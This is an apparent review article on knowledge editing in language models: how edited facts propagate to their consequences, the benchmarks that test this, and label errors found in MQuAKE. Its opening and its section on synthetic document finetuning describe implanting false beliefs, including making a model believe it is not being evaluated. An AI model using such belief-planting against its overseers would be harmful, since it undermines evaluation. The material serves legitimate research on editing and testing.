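# Testing whether an edited belief carries its consequences in language models

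## What an edited belief is and what should follow from it

A language model learns most of what it can report about the world from training text that stops at some date. Knowledge editing changes what a trained model treats as true without retraining it from scratch. Developers want to use it to correct errors and update stale facts. Safety researchers also use it to plant falsehoods on purpose. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) mentions the case of testers leading a model to believe it is not being evaluated, so that they can see how it then behaves. For either purpose, an edit is of little use unless the model also accepts what follows from the edited belief.

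*Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a footballer's transfer. Its benchmark, ELKEN, tests whether a model edited to reflect an event also gives correct answers about the event's consequences. In the example, the edit is that Lionel Messi has left Inter Miami for Inter Milan, a fictional transfer chosen so that the model cannot have seen it in training. The edited model should now answer that Messi's club is Inter Milan and that his league is Serie A, although the edit never mentions a league. It should answer "unknown" when asked who captains Inter Miami, because Messi was the captain and the edit doesn't specify a successor. It should also predict that Inter Milan's ticket revenue will rise.

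The model has to do something different to get each of these answers right. To name the club, it only has to restate the edit. To name the league, it has to combine the transfer with the older fact that Inter Milan plays in Serie A. For the captaincy, it has to drop its old answer without replacing it. The transfer does not settle the question about ticket revenue. A star of Messi's size probably fills seats, but the season could go badly or the club could cut its prices. A question like this, about what an event makes likely, is called a tendency question. Propagation occurs when the edit itself changes the model's answers about consequences.

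Most earlier work edited triples, which are facts written as subject, relation and object, such as (Messi, member of, Inter Milan). Peng and colleagues object that a single event, such as a transfer, changes several triples at once, and an editor who works in triples must find them all by hand beforehand. The existing triple-based tests also did not ask about tendencies, such as trends in ticket revenue. ELKEN therefore uses event edits, which state what happened and leave the model to work out the consequences. It contains 1,515 event edits, with 6,449 questions about facts and 10,150 about tendencies, including some whose answers should not change.

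### What "belief" means here

In this literature, a model believes a claim if it consistently responds as it would if the claim were true, across many differently worded questions and tasks. This definition doesn't require a view on whether a language model has an inner life. Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean "behaves as if it does". Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, took the same approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that one may call a raccoon's inner state a "registration" or a "data-structure", but one will still predict the raccoon's behavior by the ordinary logic of belief. They also had a reason to avoid the word "knowledge", which on the traditional account has to be true and justified. That reason is stronger in editing research, because so much of what researchers implant is false.

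One can test whether a given model has such a pattern. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put 16 prompts to a range of models about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of which was screening patients for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet at stated odds. For each case, they inferred the model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of its answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put the held-out answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. The experiment involved no edits, and its cases were all yes-or-no unknowns, so it does not show that an implanted belief would behave this way. It does show why one might expect it to, since if a single state lies behind many answers, a real change to that state should change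 them together.

ELKEN's own prompts for in-context editing tell the model to assume that the event has occurred. A model that then reasons correctly about Serie A has worked out the consequences of an assumption, and it may drop that assumption as soon as a user objects. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding notion, belief depth, which covers whether an implanted claim carries over into related tasks, whether it survives challenge, and whether the network represents it internally as it represents true statements. In the paper's experiments, prompted models often used the claim in related tasks but dropped it under pressure. So a model can show propagation, which is one part of belief, without the other parts.

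### Ways of making the edit

The simplest way to edit a belief is in-context editing, which adds the new fact or event to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In ELKEN's version, the prompt for each question includes exactly the event that is relevant to it, which is more help than a model would normally get.

Retrieval-based editing keeps all edits in an external memory. A search step finds the edit that best matches the question and adds it to the prompt. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes SERAC, a system that uses a classifier to check whether any stored edit applies to the question. If one does, a second model answers in light of that edit. Otherwise, the unedited model answers.

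Finetuning means further training. In its plain form, which Peng and colleagues tested, the model trains directly on the sentences that state the events.

Weight editing is narrower and aims to replace one stored fact. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) trained a second network to predict the necessary change to the weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which treats a middle layer of the model as a lookup table from subjects to their properties and rewrites one entry. For example, an edit can make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Because these methods take each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, Peng and colleagues judged them unsuited to events and left them out of ELKEN's trials.

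Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) instead trains the target model on a large number of documents written as if the chosen claim were true. A language model writes these documents, in forms such as news articles and textbook passages. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 of them, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

Each way of updating a model's knowledge has drawbacks. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* that text in a prompt can conflict with knowledge already stored in the weights, that weight editing has side effects and works poorly for large numbers of updates, and that further training needs a constant supply of fresh data.

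### What the edited model should and should not change

Scoring an edit requires knowing which inputs it should affect. Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. If an edit changes the British prime minister to Boris Johnson, both "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM" are in scope. All other inputs are out of scope, even those that seem related. For example, an edit to the class of one warship, the USS Lawrence, should not change the model's answer about the class of another, the USS Sumner.

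Peng and colleagues carry this over to events. Let *e* be the event, *F* the facts it changes, *T* the tendencies it changes, and *O* the knowledge it leaves alone. Write $f_{\theta}$ for the model before the edit and $f_{\theta_e}$ for the model after it. For a question *x*, with $y_e$ as the answer that the event calls for, the goal is

$$f_{\theta_e}(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \in F \cup T \\ f_{\theta}(x) & \text{if } x \in O \end{cases}$$

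In the Messi case, *F* contains his club, his league and the Inter Miami captaincy, and *T* contains the outlook for ticket revenue. His place of birth would be in *O*.

Each line of the definition gives a score. Reliability is the share of in-scope questions that the edited model answers as the edit requires:

$$\text{reliability} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_e)\in F\cup T}\;\mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_y f_{\theta_e}(y\mid x) = y_e\}$$

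The bold 1 equals one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise, $\arg\max$ picks out the model's most probable answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average. Locality is the share of out-of-scope questions that the model answers the same way before and after:

$$\text{locality} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in O}\;\mathbf{1}\{f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_{\theta}(x)\}$$

Neither score means much alone. An editing method that changed nothing would have perfect locality. Locality also doesn't measure whether answers are true. If a model gets Messi's birthplace wrong before the edit, giving the same wrong answer afterward counts as good locality.

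Peng and colleagues also report a stricter edit-level score, the share of edits for which the model answers every in-scope question correctly. This score falls quickly as the number of questions grows. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each of four questions correctly, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only about two times in three. But this is arguably the score that fits the idea of belief, since a model that places Messi at Milan but still in the American league has not incorporated the transfer.

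The definition treats $y_e$ the same way in *T* as in *F*, as if a question about ticket revenue had one correct answer, just as a question about the league does. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) reuses ELKEN but removes the tendency questions, because factors other than the edited event also influence a trend. That is true of trends, but the questions can still have answers if they are read as asking which way the event pushes, other things being equal. A model that reports the transfer but does not treat it as a reason for higher ticket sales has missed something most football fans would see at once.

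He and colleagues also use "reliability" more narrowly, to mean correct answers to the same prompts that were used to make the edit, and they score consequences separately as "portability". Reliability can therefore be high in their sense and low in ELKEN's.

### From recall to consequences

The field began with the narrow sense. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) created zsRE, one of the field's standard datasets, in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* to train systems that extract facts from text by answering questions. De Cao and colleagues later adapted it to test editing. In the version that Meng and colleagues used, each record holds a statement to edit in, a paraphrase of it and one unrelated fact. ROME scored 99.8% on the edited statements with GPT-2 XL, a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues played down this result, remarking that inserting an association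 the model can regurgitate is not hard.

They built CounterFact as a harder test. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement that the model rates as unlikely before editing, along with paraphrases and questions about neighbouring subjects whose answers the edit should not change. They chose unlikely statements in response to Hase and colleagues, who had criticised earlier tests for mostly swapping in answers the model already rated as probable. Both datasets remain in use; *MetaKE* (2026) evaluates a new editing method on them.

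Still, a paraphrase of an edit is not a consequence of it. Hase and colleagues tested consequences in 2021, with pairs such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain", but the practice spread only in 2023, with the benchmarks *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) and RippleEdits (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, 2023). Both kept the triple as the unit of editing. In 2024, ELKEN replaced the triple with the event and added tendencies, and *EVEDIT* (2024) independently expanded bare counterfactual updates into descriptions of events. Zheng and colleagues have since invented whole chains of events for the years 2030 to 2035.

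### Two ways a good score can mislead

Researchers had a strong empirical reason to move away from testing recall. After Zhong and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, it recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions that depended on them, so it was mostly repeating the edits without using them.

Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to hold that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. With one editing method, the model wrote that Curie's expertise was in medicine, but given a different opening, it wrote that he collaborated with the physicist Henri Becquerel and discovered the neutron. ROME did better on this example but has a similar limit, because its edits work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space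 Needle". Changing both takes two edits, whereas a person who changed their mind about one would normally change it about the other too.

Questions about consequences catch this failure, but a model may answer them correctly for reasons that have nothing to do with the edit. In the ticket revenue example, a person who had not heard of Messi's transfer might well predict that revenue at a famous Italian club would grow, and so might an unedited model. ELKEN would count that answer as a success because reliability depends only on the model after the edit, whereas locality compares the model before and after. Reliability therefore cannot separate an answer that the edit produced from the prior answer, the one the model would have given anyway.

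Peng and colleagues use made-up events to rule this out. They reason that if the transfer never happened, the model cannot already know its consequences. This argument works for Messi's league, since an unedited model has no reason to say Serie A. It is much weaker for ticket revenue, because a model can guess a trend correctly by luck without knowing about the event.

Slocum and colleagues ran into the problem when their unedited model already favored many of the false claims they had invented about the period after its training data ended. They had started from surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and written false versions in which those events did not occur. The false versions were more plausible given training data that predated the events. One remedy is to count changed answers instead of correct ones. The main measure in *Propagation and Pitfalls*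 (2024) is the share of answers that change from the original answer to the one the edit requires, which means asking the model every question both before and after the edit.

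## How the changed event is described

ELKEN's Messi example is easy to reason about because most people know roughly what a football transfer changes. An edit that states only a changed fact can be much harder. *EVEDIT* gives the example of an edit that makes a model treat Messi as a Dutch citizen. If the model is then asked where he was born, it could reason in two ways. If it keeps the fact that Messi was born in Argentina, he has changed citizenship and the answer is still Argentina. If it keeps the rough rule that Dutch citizens are born in the Netherlands, the answer is the Netherlands.

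Most people would say Argentina, because they know that adults can acquire a new citizenship. Other edits have no obvious interpretation. When Meng and colleagues made a model place the Space Needle in Paris, they left open whether someone had moved the tower or whether it had always stood there. Evaluators have to decide which before they can score a question about Seattle's history, because the city once had the tower only if someone moved it.

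### The deduction anchor

*EVEDIT* uses the term "deduction anchor" for the part of a model's existing knowledge that stays fixed while one reasons from the edit. In one of the paper's examples, the edit is that Messi joined Inter Miami, and the anchor is the fact that Inter Miami competes in Major League Soccer. That fact is needed to infer his league from the edit.

The paper then defines editing in terms of the anchor. Write $K$ for the statements the model accepts before the edit, $E$ for the edit, $A$ for the anchor, and $B(X)$ for everything that follows logically from a set of statements $X$. The editor first removes each old belief that the anchor and the edit together rule out, then adds the edit and draws all the conclusions:

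$$D = \{p \in K : \neg p \in B(A \cup E)\}, \qquad K' = B\big((K \setminus D) \cup E\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of removed beliefs and $K'$ is what the edited model should accept. To see what a bad anchor does, take a model with just three relevant beliefs:

- Messi was born in Argentina.
- Every Dutch citizen was born in the Netherlands.
- Messi is not a Dutch citizen.

The second is false, but it stands in for the many loose generalizations a model can pick up from text.

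If the anchor is empty, the edit rules out only the third belief, so only that one is removed. But if Messi is Dutch and every Dutch citizen was born in the Netherlands, then Messi was born there, which contradicts the remaining belief that he was born in Argentina. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so $K'$ contains every statement. *EVEDIT* calls this "knowledge explosion".

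The largest possible anchor includes every belief that the edit does not contradict by itself. It therefore contains both Messi's birthplace and the generalization, which together contradict the edit before the editor has removed anything. Taken literally, the rule for $D$ would delete all three beliefs, since a contradiction also implies the negation of each. An early version of *EVEDIT* illustrated the problem with an edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. One cannot then hold fixed both that Tokyo is in Japan and that the tower is in France.

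An anchor that contains only the birthplace avoids a contradiction, because the edited model drops the generalization and holds that Messi is a Dutch citizen born in Argentina. An anchor that contains only the generalization also avoids a contradiction, but it moves his birthplace to the Netherlands. Logic rules out the anchors that lead to contradictions, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining anchors to use.

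*EVEDIT* attributes the first mistake, the empty anchor, to Mitchell and colleagues' definition of scope, and the second, the largest anchor, to Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits. The first criticism seems harsh, because Mitchell and colleagues count "Theresa May is the UK PM" as in scope for an edit about Boris Johnson, and that judgment already relies on the background fact that Britain has one prime minister at a time.

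*EVEDIT* predicts that a language model with contradictory beliefs will lose confidence rather than start asserting everything, because two incompatible answers compete for the same probability. To test this, the experimenters told three open models that one city was near another in a different country, then asked which country the first city was in. The models' confidence in their top answer fell, apparently by more in the models that reason better. This fits the prediction, but the loss of confidence may also be a reasonable response to a bad edit, since a careful person who read that Montreal is near Paris might become less sure too.

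### From a fact to an event

*EVEDIT* proposes describing the event that changed the fact. In its example, Messi decides in 2024 to move to the Netherlands, applies for Dutch citizenship and receives it after the necessary procedures. The description doesn't mention his birthplace, but people who apply for citizenship usually come from another country, so his Argentine birth belongs in the anchor and the generalization must be dropped. The description also makes clear that he was still an Argentine citizen in 2023 and that he still won the 2022 World Cup.

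A different event could have produced the same fact. Messi might turn out to have been born and raised in the Netherlands, and then the correct answer about his birthplace would change. Computer scientists drew this distinction long before language models. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon separate "update", which brings a set of beliefs up to date after the world has changed, from "revision", which takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, and argue that the two need different rules. *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) objected that their account of update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. Still, the basic distinction explains the Messi case. Naturalization calls for an update and a newly discovered birth certificate calls for a revision, but a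 bare triple does not specify which of these happened.

The *EVEDIT* benchmark starts from the false statements in CounterFact. GPT-3.5-turbo first judged whether a future event could make each statement true. It was told to reject facts that only concern the past, such as a claim that the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress who died in 2017, is now English. This step removed nearly a third of the edits and left 15,157. For each of these, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a short description of an event that would make the statement true. For each of the 500 events used in evaluation, it also wrote four questions that can be answered from the event and one that can't, for which the correct answer is "I don't know". Human checkers judged 96.4% of the data they reviewed to be valid.

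The filter let through at least one edit it was meant to exclude. Its instructions list "Anaal Nathrakh was created in Philadelphia" as an impossible edit, since a band cannot change where it began. Yet the paper's sample events include one in which Anaal Nathrakh, "originally created in Birmingham", relocates to Philadelphia. That event is coherent, but it makes a different fact true. A description can therefore make the consequences clear by replacing the intended edit with a different one.

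*EVEDIT* also introduces a training method, Self-Edit. The unedited model writes questions about an event and answers them with the event in its prompt, saying "I don't know" when the event does not determine the answer. Further training then teaches the model to recite the event before it answers each question. The abstract reports a 55.6% improvement (the introduction says 56.6%) in factual consistency, which a separate evaluation model scores. This is a relative gain; with 100 edits to Llama-2-7B-chat, for example, the score on text completion rose from 0.320 before editing to 0.501. Retrieving the event and adding it to the prompt scored higher, at 0.719. With Self-Edit, the model answered "I don't know" to only 32% of the undecidable questions in the question-answering test.

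### What a rational reviser would conclude

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out the dominant philosophical theory of how beliefs should change, known as AGM after its originators Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Under this theory, someone who accepts a new statement should give up as few old beliefs as possible, and only where consistency requires it. If they can choose which to give up, they should start with the beliefs that have the least explanatory value, which generally means keeping a law of nature over a single factual claim. This advice is awkward in Messi's case. Giving up either his birthplace or the generalization would restore consistency by removing one belief, and always favoring general rules would mean giving up the well-documented birthplace.

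Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that the difficulty affects the whole field of model editing. If a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country, so it isn't clear what probability an edited model should give to Obama being American. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is. The problem also arises with modest edits. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, they might live in any of many other places.

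The right conclusion also depends on the model's prior beliefs. Two reasoners with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so a surprising answer after an edit may reflect an unusual prior belief rather than a failed edit. Hase and colleagues recommend testing for these beliefs, which they say no earlier editing work had done. They also object that an edit usually comes without a source. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London wants to know who said so, and a model that talks to the public has good reason to doubt some of what it is told.

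An event description helps with some of this. "Trudeau has become an American citizen" settles the compatriot case. But it's hard to think of an event that would help with another example from Hase and colleagues, an edit stating that the moon is made of cheese. It would still be unclear, for instance, whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Hase and colleagues want to test such extreme edits because a method that can change a model's core beliefs should be able to change any of them. *EVEDIT*'s filter, however, is designed to discard edits for which no plausible event exists.

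To get around the lack of agreed answers, Hase and colleagues built a small world in which the right answer is known. They generated a 204-million-token corpus from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and added dependencies by hand: a person's place of birth makes some citizenships likelier, and a person's education makes some occupations likelier. They trained an 83-million-parameter model on this corpus from scratch and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data as an ideal reasoner. To find the probability of an occupation $o_d$ for a person $s$, the Bayesian model averages over the schools $o_u$ the person may have attended:

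$$p(o_d \mid s) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid o_u)\, p(o_u \mid s)$$

An edit counts as strong new evidence about one fact, and the formula gives the resulting changes in other facts. One edit moved Grace Stone Coates's education to San Salvador University, which should have changed her likeliest occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new university but did not change the occupation. Across all the edits that should have changed a dependent answer, the model gave the edited fact correctly every time and the dependent one only 1% of the time.

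Ambiguity cannot explain that result, because the Bayesian model fixes the correct answer to each question. Some edits fail to spread even when their consequences are clear. However, the language model was tiny and had not learned the meaning of words like "not" and "or", and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better. Their world also avoids the Messi problem by design. The formula derives citizenship from birthplace and never the reverse, so a new citizenship would not change the birthplace. The researchers decided in advance which facts depend on which, and an event description has to convey the same information in words.

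### Models that contradict their own edits

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, go further and argue that models reject an injected fact when they are given no account of how it came about. After one model was edited to place the creation of cricket in Australia, its answer began by naming Australia but then said the game was actually created in England.

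They measure this with the self-refutation rate. A language model acting as a judge flags a response if the edited model asserts the new answer, explicitly denies it, and never returns to it. Some prompts ask the question directly. Others offer the old and new answers as options and tell the model to discuss the subject as well as answer, which draws out its old knowledge. The rate covers only edits whose new fact the model asserted when asked directly. An edit counts as self-refuting if any one of its responses is flagged, which makes the rate high. If each of five responses had an independent 20% chance of being flagged, the edit would count as self-refuting about two times in three.

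To test whether the cause was damage from the editing methods or the isolated fact itself, Li and colleagues took unedited models, started each answer with "The answer is" and the new fact, and let the models continue freely. When the answer began with the claim that the Egyptologist James Henry Breasted founded Singularity University, Qwen-2.5-7B wrote that this was not accurate and named Peter Diamandis and Ray Kurzweil as the founders. It contradicted the forced answer for 95.6% of edits. When the prompt also contained a news story about how the change came about, the rate fell to 6.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that isolated facts cause the problem and that better editing algorithms can do little about it.

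The forced answer is weak evidence for this. The model has not been edited, and a truthful unedited model should correct a false sentence that the experimenters wrote for it. Li and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that ordinary weight editing also does little more than force out the new answer, leaving the old knowledge in place. But if so, edited models should contradict their own answers about as often as the forced model does. For edits tested with two-step questions, five of the six editing methods they tried on Qwen had rates between 26% and 31%. Only WISE, at 74.5%, came near the forced model. Most of the methods evidently change something that a forced first sentence does not.

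The drop to 6.6% also has a simpler explanation. Each story had to pass a check that it asserted the new answer, rejected the old one as wrong or outdated, and gave a cause for the change. Reading that the old answer is wrong could be enough to make a model stop giving it, whatever cause the story gives. Li and colleagues did not test a prompt with only the new fact, or a story that rejects the old answer without explaining the change, so the experiment cannot show that the causal explanation produced the drop. Some of the stories do not describe a change in the world. In one, archivists find lost tapes proving that ABBA, not U2, originally performed *The Unforgettable Fire*. In Katsuno and Mendelzon's terms, this is a revision, because the story explains why people had been mistaken.

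Better evidence comes from CODE, the training method that Li and colleagues propose. It uses two copies of the same model. The teacher stays unedited but has the story in its prompt, and the student has to learn to answer without it. In the first stage, the teacher writes several lines of reasoning for each question, and the student trains on the one that makes the new answer most probable. In the second stage, the student writes its own responses $y$ to a question $q$, and training pulls its prediction for each next token toward the teacher's:

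$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{pre}}(\cdot \mid q, N, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\big)$$

$N$ is the story, which appears only on the teacher's side, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. On two-step questions from a version of MQuAKE, Qwen edited with CODE answered 75.3% correctly, against 34.0% for the best comparable method, and its self-refutation rate was 5.8%. When CODE and a rival method, CaKE, were both trained on extra multi-step examples, CaKE reached 87.8% and CODE reached 77.3%. But CaKE's model refuted itself on 28.6% of edits, compared with 2.2% for CODE's. A model can evidently answer a question about a consequence correctly and still deny the underlying fact when questioned another way.

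Li and colleagues also ran CODE with only the bare facts, without the stories. Qwen's self-refutation rate rose from 5.8% to 54.4%, and its accuracy fell from 75.3% to 62.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 14.8%. This comparison is much more direct evidence than the forced answers, because these models were actually edited. It gives good reason to think that a fuller description makes an edit more effective. It is still unknown whether the benefit comes from the cause given in the stories, their rejection of the old answer, or the extra text.

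### When the description contains the answers

A fuller description is also more likely to contain the answers to the test questions. *EVEDIT* includes an event in which the musician Toko Yasuda, a professional violinist until 2023, discovers a passion for the piano in 2024 and is preparing a solo concert for 2025. The questions ask which instrument Yasuda played until 2023, what Yasuda is preparing for in 2025, and when the passion for the piano began. A model can answer all three by copying from the description, so a good score is evidence of recall, not of propagation.

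The same problem affects *EVEDIT*'s evidence that events make models more confident. With questions written from the event descriptions, Llama-2-7B was more confident given the event than given the bare fact in 86.4% of cases. When the questions were written from the bare facts instead, it was more confident given the event in 55.0% of cases and more confident given the bare fact in 22.8%. Events still raised confidence more often, but much of the original advantage probably came from questions whose answers were in the text.

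Li and colleagues' stories leak answers less obviously. The story about *The Unforgettable Fire* calls ABBA a Swedish pop quartet. A question about which country the album's performers come from would look like a two-step inference, but the story contains the answer, and CODE trains the student to imitate a teacher that was given the story. The long background narratives used in synthetic document finetuning leave even more room for such leaks.

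A sensible compromise is to describe only how the change happened. "Messi applied for Dutch citizenship and received it" is enough to settle whether his birthplace changed, and it is short enough for a tester to check each question against it. Another option is to use a real event. *ViAdminShift* (2026) uses Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform to test whether a model that has learned the main change can work out the resulting facts about individual wards. This requires no invented story, but the model's training data may also include the facts about the wards. Zheng and colleagues' fictional future events avoid that risk, though someone still has to write the descriptions and decide how much to include.

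## Questions about facts the event settles

Once testers have written an edit, they have to work out which other facts it changes. Most benchmarks do this with Wikidata, where the object of one triple is often the subject of another. When one triple changes, a program can follow these links to compute the new answer to a question several steps away. That answer is right only if the other triples it relies on are still true after the edit.

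### Six tests of one changed fact

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits around six criteria. An edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling can illustrate all of them:

- Logical generalization: siblinghood runs both ways, so the new sibling must now have Prince as a sibling.
- Compositionality I: the profession of Prince's sibling is now the new sibling's profession.
- Compositionality II: Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the founder of Paisley Park Records has the new sibling too.
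- Subject aliasing: the edit also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson", his full name.
- Preservation: Prince keeps the siblings he already had, such as his sister Tyka Nelson.
- Relation specificity: his mother is still the same person.

Preservation and relation specificity test for unwanted changes, and the other four test propagation. Preservation also depends on whether a new sibling joins the old ones or replaces them. A bare triple doesn't specify which, and RippleEdits assumes that the new sibling joins them.

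The two kinds of composition use the edited fact at different steps. To name the profession of Prince's sibling, a model needs the edited fact first and then an older one. To name the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, it needs the older fact first. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, tested both kinds on 120 edits from the RippleEdits subset about well-known entities. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the model gave the edited fact correctly 96% of the time. It correctly answered 22% of the questions that use the edited fact first and none of those that use it second. The second kind probably failed because ROME attaches its edit to the subject's name, and the question about the record label doesn't mention Prince.

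### Chains of two to four facts

MQuAKE, from Zhong and colleagues, consists entirely of composed questions. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, for example, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the British prime minister. Each case is a chain of triples in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next:

$$(s_1, r_1, o_1),\ (o_1, r_2, o_2),\ \ldots,\ (o_{n-1}, r_n, o_n), \qquad 2 \le n \le 4$$

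The question gives only $s_1$ and the relations, so the model has to find each intermediate object to reach $o_n$. Editing any object along the way changes the rest of the chain.

One case concerns the film *WALL-E*, whose creator, Andrew Stanton, works for Pixar, which has its headquarters in Emeryville, California. One edit makes the 18th-century engineer James Watt the film's creator, and another moves the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. If asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, the edited model should answer Beijing. It has to combine both edits with a fact that neither mentions, that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow. It's hard to imagine an event that would make both edits true, but given the edits, the question still has only one right answer.

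The benchmark has 9,218 cases with counterfactual edits and 1,868 based on real changes. Most researchers use a subset of 3,000 counterfactual cases, with 1,000 chains of each length. Nearly two-thirds of these cases contain more than one edit, so a wrong final answer may only mean that one of the edits failed. *CaKE* (2025), which tests an editing method designed for such questions, addresses this by checking the answer at every step of the chain. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates 240 two-step questions in which the edited fact comes first from 359 in which it comes second. For each question, the experimenters ask GPT-J about the edited fact and the unedited fact, and then ask the full question. If the model gets both facts right but the full question wrong, it has failed to combine them.

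MQuAKE's scoring is lenient, because GPT-3.5-turbo wrote three phrasings of every question and a model passes if it answers any one of them correctly. Even so, GPT-J gave the original answer to only 40.5% of the questions before it was edited. Its score of 7.4% after ROME's edits is therefore a very large drop from a baseline of 40.5%.

### Errors in MQuAKE's answers

Some of MQuAKE's labels are wrong. A different team (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) audited the benchmark in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* and found that many cases conflict when testers apply their edits together, because the builders had worked out each case's answer as if its own edits were the only ones.

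For example, one case changes the official language of Helsinki from Finnish to Black Speech, which J. R. R. Tolkien invented. Another makes Shakespeare the creator of Finnish, then asks who created the official language of the city where the games company Housemarque is based. That city is Helsinki, so a model with both edits should answer Tolkien, but the labeled answer is Shakespeare. When testers edit all 3,000 cases in the subset at once, 998 of them (33%) have this kind of conflict. With 100 cases edited at once, the auditors counted 14. A case edited alone can't have this conflict.

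Editing one case can change the correct answer in another, unedited case. For example, an edit that makes the Indian actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen also changes the answer to an unedited case's question about which continent his country is on. The audit found that with just 100 cases edited, overlaps like this affect 67% of the 3,000-case subset and 76% of the set based on real changes. Zhong and colleagues' original procedure scores only the edited cases, so these overlaps could not have distorted its results. They matter if a tester also scores unedited cases. The auditors argue that testers should do so, because a method might handle edited facts well and ruin the model's answers about everything else.

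Another 672 of the 3,000 cases have incomplete questions. One chain runs from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but all three phrasings ask only about Mohler's religion. An edit that gives him a new employer therefore changes the label without changing the right answer to the question as written. The auditors also found a few duplicates, and conflicting edits that name either Nintendo or Fiat as the maker of the Ford Mustang.

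The auditors resolve the conflicts by hiding, for each case, any edits from other cases that would change its chain. They can do this only when the edits are stored in an external memory. Weight editing puts every edit into the same model, so for weight-editing methods the auditors selected 6,334 cases that don't conflict with one another. They used Llama-3.1-405B to rewrite the questions.

With all 3,000 cases edited, the auditors' own retrieval method, GWalk, scored 39.57% on the original subset and 71.53% on the corrected one, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Repairing the conflicts alone brought it to 71.36%, a gain of about 32 points, which is what one might expect if a third of the labels had been wrong. With 100 cases edited, the same repair raised accuracy on the edited cases from 38% to 70%, but the auditors had counted conflicts in only 14 cases at that size, so wrong labels can't account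 for the whole gain. Hiding edits may also have made the task easier by leaving fewer misleading ones to retrieve.

MQuAKE's first authors confirmed the errors, and their team released a second version of the subset that removes the conflicts between edited cases but still has 633 incomplete questions. *CaKE* reports results on both versions, so the original labels were still in use in 2025.

### How ELKEN lists what an event changes

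An event edit has no single triple to start a chain from, so Peng and colleagues worked out the consequences once for each type of event and then filled in the names.

They began with 16 event types that are likely to change facts, which they took from MAVEN and ACE 2005, two collections of text with labeled events. The types include births, deaths, marriages, election wins, company acquisitions and player transfers. They also selected 81 widely used Wikidata relations. For each event type, they wrote one template with placeholders, such as "[Player A] transferred to [Club B]".

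Three of the paper's authors, acting as annotators, then identified the subjects directly involved in each type of event, which for a transfer are the player, the new club and the old club. For each subject, they went through the relations and listed every triple that the event definitely changes, along with its new value. One author then combined the lists, which makes a missing consequence less likely but may let in a doubtful entry that only one annotator thought of. Restricting the lists to directly involved subjects keeps them short but leaves out some definite changes, such as the new teammate that all of Inter Milan's other players gain when Messi arrives.

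To turn the templates into events, Peng and colleagues sampled 100 entities of each required kind from Wikidata. They favored names that occur often in Wikipedia, with a cap to keep the most famous from dominating, and removed unreasonable combinations such as a dead player joining a club. Frequent names make sense because a model can't infer a player's new league if it has learned nothing about the club.

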